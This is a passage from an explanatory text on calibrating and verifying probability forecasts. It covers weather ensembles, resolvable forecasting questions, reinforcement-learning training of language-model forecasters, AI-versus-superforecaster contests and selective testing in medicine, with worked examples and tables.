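Kahneman and Klein give lending as a case where algorithms should replace human judgment. Defaults are rare and hard to predict, and an algorithm uses weak cues more consistently than a loan officer does. They call the result an unequivocal improvement, with fairer and faster decisions at lower cost. These are good reasons to prefer the algorithm, but they don't show that 3% of the borrowers it gives a 3% default risk will default, especially among applicants that lenders reject.

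### The questions applied to eleven settings

The table lists the settings alphabetically and gives typical answers. A particular deployment may do better or worse.

| Setting and prediction | Resolves? | How soon? | Which cases? | Does acting change it? | Is the record the thing predicted? | Enough similar cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising: the user clicks | Yes | Seconds | Every ad shown | Somewhat, through placement | Mostly; some clicks are accidental or automated | Yes, except for new ads |
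| Assistant: a factual answer is correct | Only if someone checks | Minutes to never | The few answers people check | Rarely | Often not; users may like wrong answers | Many answers, few outcomes |
| Coding agent: the change works | Usually | Minutes for tests, months for hidden bugs | Tasks with tests or a reviewer | Yes, if a reviewer repairs the code | Partly; tests miss faults | Often |
| Hiring: the applicant performs well | Only if hired | Months to years | People who got the job | Yes, through training and mentoring | Partly; a manager's rating stands in for performance | Only at large employers |
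| Lawsuit: the claimant wins at trial | Rarely | Often years | Cases that reach a verdict | Yes, by encouraging a settlement | Yes, if there is a verdict | Few |
| Lending: the borrower defaults | Only if approved | A year or more | Approved applicants | Yes, through loan terms | Mostly; some late payers catch up | Yes at large lenders, but they share one economy |
| Long-term illness: it worsens within five years | Usually | Up to five years | Patients who stay in follow-up | Yes, through treatment | Mostly | Depends on the disease |
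| Pretrial release: the defendant misses court | Only if released | Weeks to months | Released defendants | Yes, through detention, supervision or reminders | Mostly; some absences are innocent | Yes in large courts |
| Public events: a stated event happens by a date | Yes, if well worded | Days to years | Nearly every question | Rarely | Depends on the wording | Many questions, few close matches |
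| Sepsis: it develops within 12 hours | Usually | Hours to days | Most reliably, patients who get tested | Yes, through treatment | Partly; definitions differ | Yes in large hospitals |
| Weather: it rains tomorrow | Yes | A day | Every forecast for a place with a gauge | No | Yes, at the gauge | Yes |

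## Weather: every forecast is checked within days

Weather forecasting does well on all six questions. Outcomes arrive quickly, in just over two weeks even for a 15-day forecast. Every forecast gets an outcome, because a gauge records rain whether the forecaster gave it a 5% or a 95% chance. The forecast doesn't affect the rain. Forecasts of losses lack this advantage, because people who expect a flood can move their cars and reduce the damage. US forecasters predict the chance of at least 0.01 inches of precipitation at a point, and a gauge measures almost exactly that. Similar cases also build up quickly.

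### The human record

The Travelers Weather Service in Hartford, Connecticut, began issuing rain probabilities in 1955, and the US government's weather service started a nationwide programme in 1965 (Winkler and Murphy, 1975, *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*). The plan included checking from the start. In a memo, a regional office of the U.S. Weather Bureau assigned its Scientific Services Division to monitor the trial.

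Forecasters could see within a day whether it had rained at the official gauge. Some also had access to summaries, the kind of feedback that helped people most in laboratory studies. *Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974), a survey of 689 government forecasters, cites a 1967 memorandum on using the Central Region's "verification printout" to improve rain probabilities. But good feedback didn't guarantee that forecasters published what they believed. About half of those surveyed were influenced by how they thought the public understood the numbers. Some shifted their forecasts towards a plain yes or no, and others towards the base rate.

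Winkler and Murphy tested 14 forecasters in St. Louis in the winter of 1972–73, collecting 771 sets of probabilities. The average probability the forecasters gave for rain at a point in the area was within 0.002 of the observed frequency of 0.227. Their low probabilities tended to be slightly too high and their high ones slightly too low, so they were a little underconfident.

The same people did much worse on the chance of rain anywhere in the area, which the experimenters checked with 20 gauges. They gave it an average probability of 24%, but it happened 33.2% of the time. Rain somewhere in the area must be at least as likely as rain at any one point, yet on 59 occasions they gave it a lower probability. Forecasters normally got outcomes from only one gauge, so they had little chance to learn about the area as a whole. Confusion over definitions may also have contributed, since 35.6% of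 the surveyed forecasters preferred to define a rain probability as the chance of rain somewhere in the area.

*Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reports similarly mixed results for four temperature forecasters in Denver. Two of them gave ranges that they thought had a 50% or 75% chance of containing the temperature, and the ranges contained it 45% and 73% of the time. The other two estimated the chance that the temperature would fall within a range of fixed width. Their estimates averaged 60% for a 5°F range and 80% for a 9°F range, but the temperature fell within those ranges 46% and 66% of the time. With only two forecasters per method, the difference may be due to the forecasters and not the method.

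Commercial forecasters had access to the same outcomes but didn't always make full use of them. Bickel, Floehr and Kim describe an earlier analysis of about 169,000 rain probabilities that The Weather Channel issued between 2004 and 2006. The probabilities were fairly well calibrated less than three days ahead and less so beyond that. The channel's policies, including a rule against forecasting 50%, were partly responsible for the miscalibration.

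### How to check an ensemble

Weather services now get most of their probabilities from ensembles. An ensemble is a set of runs of the same forecast, with slightly different starting conditions or random changes during each run. Each run is called a member. If 40 of 50 members have rain at a place, the raw probability of rain there is 80%, and an analyst can plot such probabilities on a reliability diagram. Two other checks are standard for quantities such as temperature and wind speed.

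The first is the spread-skill ratio:

spread-skill ratio = typical distance of members from the ensemble mean / typical error of the ensemble mean

The spread and the error are both root-mean-square averages, with a small correction for the number of members. If members typically differ from their mean by 1.5°C and the mean typically misses the real temperature by 2°C, the ratio of spread to error is 0.75. The ensemble is too narrow, or overconfident, when the ratio is below 1 and too wide when it is above 1.

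The second check is the rank histogram. The analyst sorts the ensemble members from lowest to highest and notes where the observation falls among them. Fifty members leave 51 possible positions, and if the ensemble is calibrated, each should receive about 2% of the observations. A U-shaped histogram means too many observations fall near or beyond the ends, so the ensemble is too narrow. A hump means it is too wide, and a slope means the members are systematically too high or too low. *Vernier* (2026), which describes an AI model of surface weather at very fine detail, gives an example with 64 members. The measured wind speed should have been below all of them in 1.5% of hours but was in 11.6%.

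Averages can hide errors in both checks. Suppose an ensemble has a spread of 2°C everywhere, but its mean is typically off by 1°C at half the stations and by 2.65°C at the other half. The overall error is √((1² + 2.65²)/2), or about 2°C, so the ratio is 1 even though the ensemble is badly calibrated at every station. *Xaurora* (2026) deals with this by grouping locations by their forecast spread and comparing spread with error in each group.

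### How well calibrated the AI ensembles are

Many AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based forecast model. Developers usually test against ERA5 too, and some recent ensembles do very well on that test. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reports spread-skill ratios approaching 1 for NVIDIA's model on forecasts from 2020. The ensemble was slightly too wide for the first 24 hours and then too narrow, before its rank histogram gradually flattened. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reports ratios within 4% of 1 from the third day onwards. The developers had to design for this, since removing either of two components made the ensemble too narrow.

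The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an AI ensemble, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one, IFS. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) found that the AI ensemble's spread tended to be too large outside the tropics. In the tropics, its spread was notably smaller than that of IFS after the first few days.

A stricter test found more overconfidence. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the weather between 2022 and 2024 fell inside the ranges given by AIFS, GenCast (from Google DeepMind) and NeuralGCM (a Google model that combines physics and AI). In most cases the ranges were too narrow, so a 90% range contained less than 90% of the outcomes, but some were too wide, including some of NeuralGCM's rainfall ranges. The errors also varied by region. GenCast's temperature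 ranges needed large corrections over India and the Andes, and AIFS's did over central Africa.

### Recalibrating on the last 60 days

Because outcomes arrive every day, a weather service can keep refitting a correction to recent ones. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, did this for wind speed at 9,246 stations, using 50-member forecasts from IFS and AIFS for 1 to 15 days ahead. Their simpler method replaces the ensemble with a bell curve cut off at zero, since wind speed can't be negative. Two formulas set its centre μ and its width σ:

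μ = a + b² × (ensemble mean)

σ² = c² + d² × (ensemble variance)

The numbers a and b correct winds that are systematically too strong or too weak, and c and d correct a spread that is too narrow or too wide. The procedure has four steps:

1. For one station and one forecast length, collect the forecasts from a 60-day window and the wind speeds that the station measured.
2. Find the a, b, c and d that would have given those 60 forecasts the best score.
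3. Apply the formulas to the new ensemble and issue the corrected forecast.
4. The next day, drop the oldest forecast from the window, add the newest one with a known outcome, and fit again.

The score in step 2 is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to quantities. For every possible wind speed, the CRPS takes the difference between the forecast probability that the wind will be at or below that speed and the outcome (1 if it was, 0 if it wasn't). It squares these differences and adds them up, so a lower score is better.

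The window has to be short enough to follow the seasons and long enough to give stable results. Kocsis and Baran also tried 30 days, but the fits became unstable for forecasts more than 10 days ahead. Waiting for outcomes also delayed the start of their test. Their data began on 1 July 2025, so the sixtieth forecast dated from 29 August, and its 15-day outcome arrived on 13 September. The test ran from that day to 30 November.

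They also tried quantile regression, which estimates 50 points of the distribution directly and doesn't assume a bell curve. This method has more parameters to fit, so they pooled stations with similar winds and forecast errors into 100 groups.

| | Before correction | Bell-curve correction | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS score compared with IFS, 1 day ahead | 4.6% worse | 2.7% worse | 2.8% worse |
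| AIFS score compared with IFS, 10 days ahead | 3.7% worse | 0.1% better | Equal |
| Stations where the two differed significantly, 1 day ahead | 64.1% | 25.0% | 26.2% |
| Stations where the two differed significantly, 10 days ahead | 52.6% | 16.0% | 19.2% |
| Both systems compared with recent local winds | Worse | Better up to day 11 | Better up to day 11 |
| Rank histogram | Strongly U-shaped | Much flatter | Flattest |

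Before correction, both IFS and AIFS scored worse than a forecast made from the station's last 50 wind measurements. This is partly because each ensemble forecasts the wind for grid points, about 9 km apart in IFS and 30 km apart in AIFS, while a station measures it at one spot. Past measurements from that spot already reflect the effects of nearby hills and buildings, and the correction adds this local information to the forecast. Most of IFS's advantage over AIFS disappears once both have been corrected, so someone choosing between them on raw scores would overrate it.

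The correction left some overconfidence, and 79 days is too short to test it in every season. ECMWF also upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026, and a 60-day window takes about two and a half months to fill with 15-day outcomes from a new version.

### Adjusting after every hit and miss

Asch and colleagues used a different method, called online conformal prediction, which adjusts a range after each outcome. Take a 90% range for the temperature in five days' time. The system adds some padding to both ends, and five days later it checks whether the temperature fell inside. If it didn't, the padding for later forecasts grows by 0.9 of a chosen step size. If it did, the padding shrinks by 0.1 of a step. With a step of 0.1°C, a miss adds 0.09°C and a hit removes 0.01°C, so the padding stays level only when there are nine hits for every miss. (The version they ran adjusts percentiles instead of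 degrees, on the same principle.)

This leads to a guarantee that doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or on a stable climate. Over T forecasts,

share of misses = 0.1 + (final padding − starting padding) / (step size × T)

As long as the padding stays bounded, the last term shrinks towards zero as T grows. In the tests, coverage came within one percentage point of the target in days and within a tenth of a point after about a month.

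The guarantee covers only the long-run average. Ranges that included every possible temperature on nine days out of ten, and none on the tenth, would satisfy it. Asch and colleagues therefore also checked the CRPS, which barely changed. Their correction treats each place and each variable separately, so it doesn't preserve the links between them. A grid operator who needs the chance of low wind at several sites at once can't get it from the corrected ranges.

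### Where feedback is thin even here

Extreme weather is rare by definition. If an event has a 1% chance each day, estimating its rate to within half a percentage point takes 1,520 outcomes, or more than four years of daily records from one station. Pooling stations helps less than their number suggests, because one storm can hit hundreds of them.

All three models that Asch and colleagues tested had worse coverage on days when the temperature or rainfall was above the local 95th percentile for the date. The conformal correction helped with extreme temperatures but only marginally with extreme rain, and its guarantee doesn't apply to extremes. However, part of the drop in coverage comes from choosing days by their outcome. In a stable climate, a forecaster who always gives the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of past weather is right 90% of the time, but always wrong on days above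 the 95th percentile. A fairer check would group days by the forecast, for example all the days given a 20% chance of extreme heat, and count how many were extremely hot.

Seasonal forecasts take a long time to check, and the climate changes in the meantime. *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* (Wilks, 2000) examined US government forecasts of whether a season's temperature and rainfall would fall in the lowest, middle or highest third of values from 1961–90. The average probability for each category stayed close to one third, but the late 1990s were warmer and wetter than 1961–90, so the forecasts were too cold and too dry. The temperature forecasts still had substantial discrimination, meaning that warm seasons were more common when forecasters had given them a higher probability.

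Recalibration could in principle have fixed this, but there were few recent outcomes to fit it to. The longest forecasts took more than 15 months to resolve. A year contains only four separate seasons, so collecting 246 outcomes for one place would take over 60 years. The US data covered 102 areas, but these were far from independent because a typical forecast map had three or fewer major features. Outcomes are also scarce for AI climate models. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) found that several AI ensembles were too narrow at the monthly scale in the years kept for testing, but there were too few months to rule out chance.

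Feedback also varies by region. Of the 9,246 stations that Kocsis and Baran used, 7,533 were north of 20°N and only 799 were between 20°S and 20°N, a tropical band that covers about a third of the Earth's surface. Places without a station have no local measurements for fitting a forecast correction.

Where instruments are missing, ERA5 is a good substitute outcome for many purposes. But a model trained on ERA5 may have learned its errors, and checking the model against ERA5 won't reveal them. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) checked an AI ensemble against both ERA5 and weather stations. Against ERA5, its average spread-skill ratio was between 0.93 and 1.03 for forecasts of 1 to 10 days. At the stations, a version tuned for them had ratios of 0.84 to 0.93 for temperature and 0.80 to 0.97 for wind speed, so it was more overconfident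 there. Some of this gap may come from local effects that stations pick up and the ensemble doesn't represent, so it doesn't prove that ERA5 is wrong. But farmers and wind-farm operators have to deal with those local effects, so the station results are the ones that matter to them.

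## Forecasting public events: questions written so that they resolve

Rain forecasts can be checked against routine gauge readings, but to check forecasts of elections, court rulings and company results, someone first has to write questions that can resolve. "Will the US job market weaken next year?" can't resolve, because two reasonable people could look at the same year and disagree. A better question is "Will the US unemployment rate for March 2027 be above 4.5%, according to the first figure the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes?"

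That version has a date and a source, and the words "first figure" prevent an argument if the bureau later revises the number. It still needs a rule for who decides unclear cases and what happens if the source fails. In those cases the platform often annuls the question, so nobody is scored on it. Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, has annulled about 8% of its questions. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, also points to recurring disputes at Polymarket and Kalshi, two exchanges where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens.

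In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), at the same company, used language models for the whole process. Their agents drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other agents then removed duplicates and anything that looked vague, trivial or hard to resolve, which left 1,499. The drafting agents had to search the web as they worked, because without research, models tended to write questions that sounded plausible but made no sense, such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when it had already been delayed to 2026.

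Three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question, and a fourth running on Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie on the 131 where they disagreed. A human expert then rechecked 100 questions and found two wrong answers. The expert would also have annulled three questions, two of which the agents had failed to annul. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one of the three, and the named source didn't publish the required figure for the other two. Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of about 4%, half that of Metaculus, but with only 100 questions checked, the true rate could be from 1% to 8%. Wrong answers matter most for very confident forecasts, just as recording errors matter most for rare events.

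### What these questions leave out

Bosse and colleagues kept a question only if an agent was very certain that another agent could resolve it. This filter is sensible for a test, but it would exclude much of what people want to know. A manager may want to know whether a competitor is becoming a serious threat, for example, and no dated source will ever settle that. The filter also excludes most conditional, causal and long-range questions. A forecaster's calibration on the questions that pass is therefore weak evidence of its calibration on the rest.

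The remaining questions are not fully independent. Of the 1,499 in the set, 121 concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and a single agreement could settle many of those at once. The auditor also has to wait for the closing date, because a question like "Will it happen by 2030?" can resolve early only as a yes. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) found that including such early outcomes raised the observed frequency of events on Metaculus by 1.47 percentage points.

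Within these limits, the feedback is good, and crowds of human forecasters do well. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an October 2026 analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Overall, events happened at roughly the rates forecast, but forecasts were systematically too high or too low in some of the most consequential areas.

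### Training a model on what happened

Resolved questions can train a forecaster as well as test one. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. For forecasting, it works like this:

1. Choose a past date and write a question about an event that resolved after it.
2. Hide everything published after that date. The event should also have happened after the model's original training data ended, or the model may simply remember the result.
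3. Have the model answer the question several times. Each answer is a stretch of reasoning that ends in a probability.
4. Find out what happened, and score each probability with a proper scoring rule.
5. Adjust the model so that the reasoning behind the better-than-average forecasts becomes more likely and the rest becomes less likely. Then move on to the next questions.

Suppose the reward is one minus the Brier score, and the model gives four answers, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, for an event that happened. The rewards are 0.99, 0.91, 0.84 and 0.64, with an average of 0.845. The update makes the first two answers more likely, 0.6 very slightly less likely and 0.4 much less likely. This one event can't show whether 0.9 was too high. But if similar events happen only 70% of the time, 0.9 gets a reward of only 0.19 the other 30% of the time, and over many questions the model learns to answer closer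 to 0.7.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions in this way, with four answers to each. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which penalizes confident mistakes more harshly than the Brier score does. A separate model with access to later news determined the outcomes and never saw the forecasts. The table gives results on two sets of later questions, 293 that people wrote for Metaculus and 500 that the team generated automatically.

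| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | ECE, Metaculus | Brier score, generated | ECE, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Same, median of seven answers | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

On the Metaculus questions, training improved the Brier score by 27% and halved the calibration error. The score before training was poor, judged against the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time. Still, the trained model beat one seven times its size. Taking the median of seven answers made calibration slightly worse on both question sets, so asking an overconfident model repeatedly does not replace training on outcomes.

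Ordinary recalibration might have achieved much of the same gain. Shifting the predictions in each bin to match the observed frequency lowers the Brier score by at least the square of the ECE. The ECE here is 0.218, so the score would fall by at least about 0.047, taking the untrained model from 0.247 to 0.200 or better on the Metaculus questions. This estimate is optimistic because it uses the same outcomes to fit and test the correction. But Turtel and colleagues didn't include a recalibrated model in their comparison, so an operator with a few hundred outcomes should try this simpler correction before reinforcement learning.

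### Letting the model find its own evidence

Turtel and colleagues gave their model a fixed set of articles. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) instead trained an agent that could search the web, read pages and look up financial data before answering. They trained it on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions with a Brier-score reward. On 265 later questions, the agent's expected calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, a drop of 31%. The error fell by 34% in a version that could see the market price and by 39% in one that could neither see the price nor search.

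The calibration figures are less precise than they appear. Afifi and colleagues sorted the forecasts into ten equal bins of about 26 outcomes each. With bins that small, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of roughly 0.06 to 0.08 by chance. The untrained model also failed to answer 21% of the questions, while the trained one answered nearly all of them, so the two figures cover slightly different sets of questions.

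The agent's calibration improved by 31%, but its forecasts were still slightly less accurate than answering 50% every time, with a Brier score of 0.254 compared with 0.25. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 with the same tools, and three other commercial models did worse. All four also had a higher ECE than the trained agent. Afifi and colleagues made the questions hard by keeping only those that the market had priced between 10% and 90%, but the market price still scored 0.189. The calibration improvement alone could mislead someone deciding whether to pay for the agent's forecasts.

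### How a routine step causes overconfidence

In the last step of the training procedure, the developer subtracts the average reward for each question from the reward for each forecast on that question. GRPO, a popular algorithm for this, normally also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the question's rewards. The division gives each question's rewards the same spread, so questions whose rewards vary more don't dominate. Turtel and colleagues left out the division.

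Suppose a model faces ten similar questions, each about an event with a true probability of 80%, and it answers 0.75 half the time and 0.85 the other half. Eight of the events happen. For each of these, 0.85 scores 0.04 more than 0.75 (0.9775 against 0.9375), for a total advantage of 0.32. For each of the two events that don't happen, 0.75 scores 0.16 more (0.4375 against 0.2775), also 0.32 in total. The two advantages cancel, so the model's average answer stays at the true probability of 0.8.

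Dividing by the standard deviation makes all those score gaps the same size. The higher answer now scores better eight times out of ten and worse twice, always by the same amount, so the model raises its forecast. At 0.9, the higher of two nearby answers still scores better eight times out of ten, so the model keeps moving towards certainty. For events with a true probability below 50%, it moves towards zero. A proper scoring rule works because a confident miss lowers the score much more than a confident hit raises it, and the division removes that difference.

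Bereket and Leskovec showed in 2025 that the division can cause overconfidence when outcomes are yes or no. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis in *ALPHABET* to questions with several possible answers, where the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them from one answer to another. In their experiments, the division made the probability scores worse but hardly changed how often the answer the model rated most likely was right. A developer who tracked only accuracy would probably miss the problem.

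Ye and colleagues also got more training out of each outcome by having their agent forecast the same event on several dates before it resolved, with more news available each time. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks and worked better than training on one date per event. Their best version gave the highest probability to the right answer 50.5% of the time on one test, up from 41.6%. The extra forecasts would be much less useful for checking calibration, because forecasts of the same event share one outcome and a surprise would make all of them wrong.

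### When the answers leak into the test

Developers like to test on past questions because they don't have to wait for outcomes, but the answers can leak to the model. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish two kinds of leak. The material the model reads while forecasting may contain information from after the forecast date, or its training data may contain the outcome.

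Leaked outcomes inflate accuracy and can also make a model's confidence look justified. A model that has seen the results can assign 97% probability to its answers and be right 97% of the time. On a real future question, it may be just as confident with much less evidence. A correction fitted to the leaked test would not reduce that confidence, because the past outcomes appeared to support it.

A developer can avoid the second kind of leak by using only events from after the model's training data ended, so each newer model needs newer questions. Keeping later information out of web searches is harder, because websites edit old pages, many pages have no date, and an article on another subject may mention the outcome in passing. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed search results with late dates, and had another model check what was left.

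Strict filters cause a different problem, because a test that uses them may understate how well the same agent would do with full access to current news. In one example run, the agent had to forecast, as of 11 June 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of that month. The filter rejected two pages that the agent tried to open, and one search returned only an article from August 2024 about the coming US election. The agent answered 20%, and no meeting took place.

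The reliable solution is to forecast first and wait for the outcome. Bosse and colleagues had agents research their questions in October 2025 and resolved them the following January, so most of the answers didn't exist yet when the agents did the research. Using that research, GPT-5 scored 0.149 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.134. Always forecasting the base rate, about 29%, would have scored 0.207. These scores aren't comparable with those from Afifi and colleagues, because Bosse and colleagues included questions with fairly obvious answers, which Afifi and colleagues had removed.

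### Where AI forecasters stand

ForecastBench is one of two continuing contests that compare AI systems with very good human forecasters on events that haven't happened yet. It uses superforecasters, people with an exceptional record at predicting public events. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute tested for a difference in accuracy and got p-values of 0.41 for the top system, from a company called Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from Google DeepMind and xAI. None of these values is close to ruling out equal accuracy, but they don't prove it either.

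Metaculus runs the other contest, FutureEval, in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best AI bots. The score on a yes/no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, which corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −1.25 on 99 questions in spring 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37.

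*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead shrank to 0.26 points a question in the summer. The two-sided p-value was 0.935, so a gap at least this large would be almost certain to appear by chance between equal teams. That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either side could have a moderate lead. Individual professionals still took the top four places in a combined ranking, but in the spring they had taken nine of the top ten.

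The choice of bots also matters. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so the finding of parity applies to the best systems and is little evidence about an AI forecaster picked at random. The best systems also do well in open competition. De Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's main summer tournament on 20 August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

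These results all concern overall accuracy, which combines calibration with discrimination. A bot team could tie with the professionals by finding more evidence, even if it was more overconfident. Anyone who plans to treat a bot's 80% forecast as an 80% chance still needs to see its reliability diagram.

### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result on several grounds. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections deserve attention. The human forecasts date from July 2024, so comparing them with AI forecasts on later questions requires a statistical adjustment. Superforecasters also normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts, but in this study they worked largely alone and with little updating.

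The institute had listed the age of the baseline among its own caveats, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. FutureEval avoids most of this objection because its professionals answer the same questions as the bots at about the same time. In the spring contest, the professionals could read and discuss each other's forecasts, and they had three days for each question, while the bots had an hour and a half. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's contests as evidence that people were still well ahead, but it did so before Metaculus published the spring results in September.

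The other main objection is that a model could score well by copying market prices. For questions taken from prediction platforms, ForecastBench shows forecasters the platform's probability from ten days before the forecasts are due. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) tested this objection by comparing 527 entries with the market price on the due date, which was somewhat more accurate than the older price that forecasters saw. Of these entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after correction for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it.

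The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some referred to them in their explanations, so the comparison between people and machines is fair in that respect. Using a good price is also reasonable, since a customer who wants the best probability should want the forecaster to look at it. But the results don't show how these systems would do without a price. ForecastBench runs its own simple models with and without the price. On an index where answering 50% every time scores 50, they scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, while copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

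ForecastBench's questions about data series are better evidence of independent skill than its market questions, because there is no market price to copy. AI systems matched superforecasters on them in May 2026, and by July 17, AI submissions ranked above superforecasters in the preliminary results. The institute cautions that these questions suit language models, which can look up a lot of data and work out base rates quickly. Good Judgment adds that some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

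Many practical questions have neither a market price nor a long data series. If a manufacturer asks an AI forecaster whether a new supplier will deliver on time, the leaderboards offer only indirect evidence of how reliable the answer is. The manufacturer would do better to include a delivery date in each question, log the forecast, and record when the goods arrive.

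## Medicine: outcomes seen for some patients and changed by treatment

Hospitals record a lot about their patients, and many medical predictions can be checked within days. But doctors choose which patients get the test that would show whether a prediction was right, and they try to prevent the bad outcomes that a model predicts. Either practice can make a calibrated model look badly miscalibrated.

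### When doctors choose whom to test

Suppose a model gives each of 2,000 patients a 20% risk of a disease, and 400 of them have it, so the predictions are calibrated. Doctors notice a warning sign that the model doesn't use, such as grey, sweaty skin. Of the 500 patients with the sign, 50% have the disease, compared with 10% of the 1,500 without it. Doctors test 90% of the patients with the sign and 10% of the others.

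| | Patients | Ill | Tested | Tested and ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the sign | 500 | 250 | 450 | 225 |
| Without the sign | 1,500 | 150 | 150 | 15 |
| All | 2,000 | 400 | 600 | 240 |

The tests find disease in 240 of 600 patients, or 40%, which is twice the predicted risk. Of the 1,400 untested patients, 160 have the disease, or about 11%. An auditor with only the test results would conclude that the model badly underestimates risk.

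This is the problem of selective labels, which courts also have with defendants they detain. Medical statisticians have long studied a related problem, verification bias, in which a diagnostic test appears better or worse than it is because doctors verify its results in only some patients.

The standard correction is inverse-probability weighting. If eᵢ is the chance that patient i would get tested, and yᵢ is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one, the auditor calculates

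estimated rate = Σ(yᵢ / eᵢ) / Σ(1 / eᵢ)

over the tested patients. Each tested patient with the sign counts as 1/0.9, or 1.11 patients, and each one without it counts as 1/0.1, or 10. The weighted number of ill patients is 225 × 1.11 + 15 × 10 = 400, and the weighted total is 450 × 1.11 + 150 × 10 = 2,000, which gives the true rate of 20%. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* applies the same idea to a comparison of two diagnostic tests. Where doctors had verified 109 of the 111 patients with a given pair of results, it multiplies the counts by 111/109.

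The weights make the estimate less precise. In the example, 15 ill patients represent 150, so a few more or fewer would shift the estimate noticeably. The 600 weighted outcomes are about as informative as 430 from randomly chosen patients.

Weighting also requires a record of whatever led doctors to test. If nobody wrote down the warning sign, the auditor knows only that doctors tested 600 of 2,000 patients. Every tested patient then gets the same weight of 3.33, and the estimate stays at 40%. Even with a record of the sign, weighting would fail if doctors tested only patients who had it, because no tested patient could represent those without it.

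### Which measures survive selection

The example would not be a problem for calibration if the model used the warning sign. A calibrated model would then assign a probability of 50% to patients with the sign and 10% to the others. The test results would match these probabilities, since 225 of 450 is 50% and 15 of 150 is 10%.

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, examined this more generally by simulating 10,000 patients and a perfectly calibrated model, then hiding some outcomes in five different ways. They tracked calibration and measured discrimination with the AUROC, among other scores. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means the model tends to rank healthy patients as higher risk than ill ones.

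| Outcomes that remain visible | How calibration looks | AUROC (true value 0.84) |
|---|---|---|
| A random half | Correct | 0.84 |
| Mostly hard cases, with predictions near 50% | Correct | 0.68 |
| Mostly easy cases, with predictions near 0% or 100% | Correct | 0.91 |
| All healthy patients but only half of the ill ones | Predictions look too high | 0.84 |
| All ill patients but only half of the healthy ones | Predictions look too low | 0.84 |

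A calibrated model looks calibrated among tested patients if testing depends only on the model's inputs, because patients with the same inputs are then equally likely to be ill whether or not they are tested. It looks miscalibrated if ill patients are more or less likely to be tested than healthy patients with the same inputs. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 20% risk, and 20 of them are ill. If doctors test all 20 ill patients but only 40 of the 80 healthy ones, the observed rate is 33%. It falls to 11% if they test all the healthy patients but only 10 of the ill ones.

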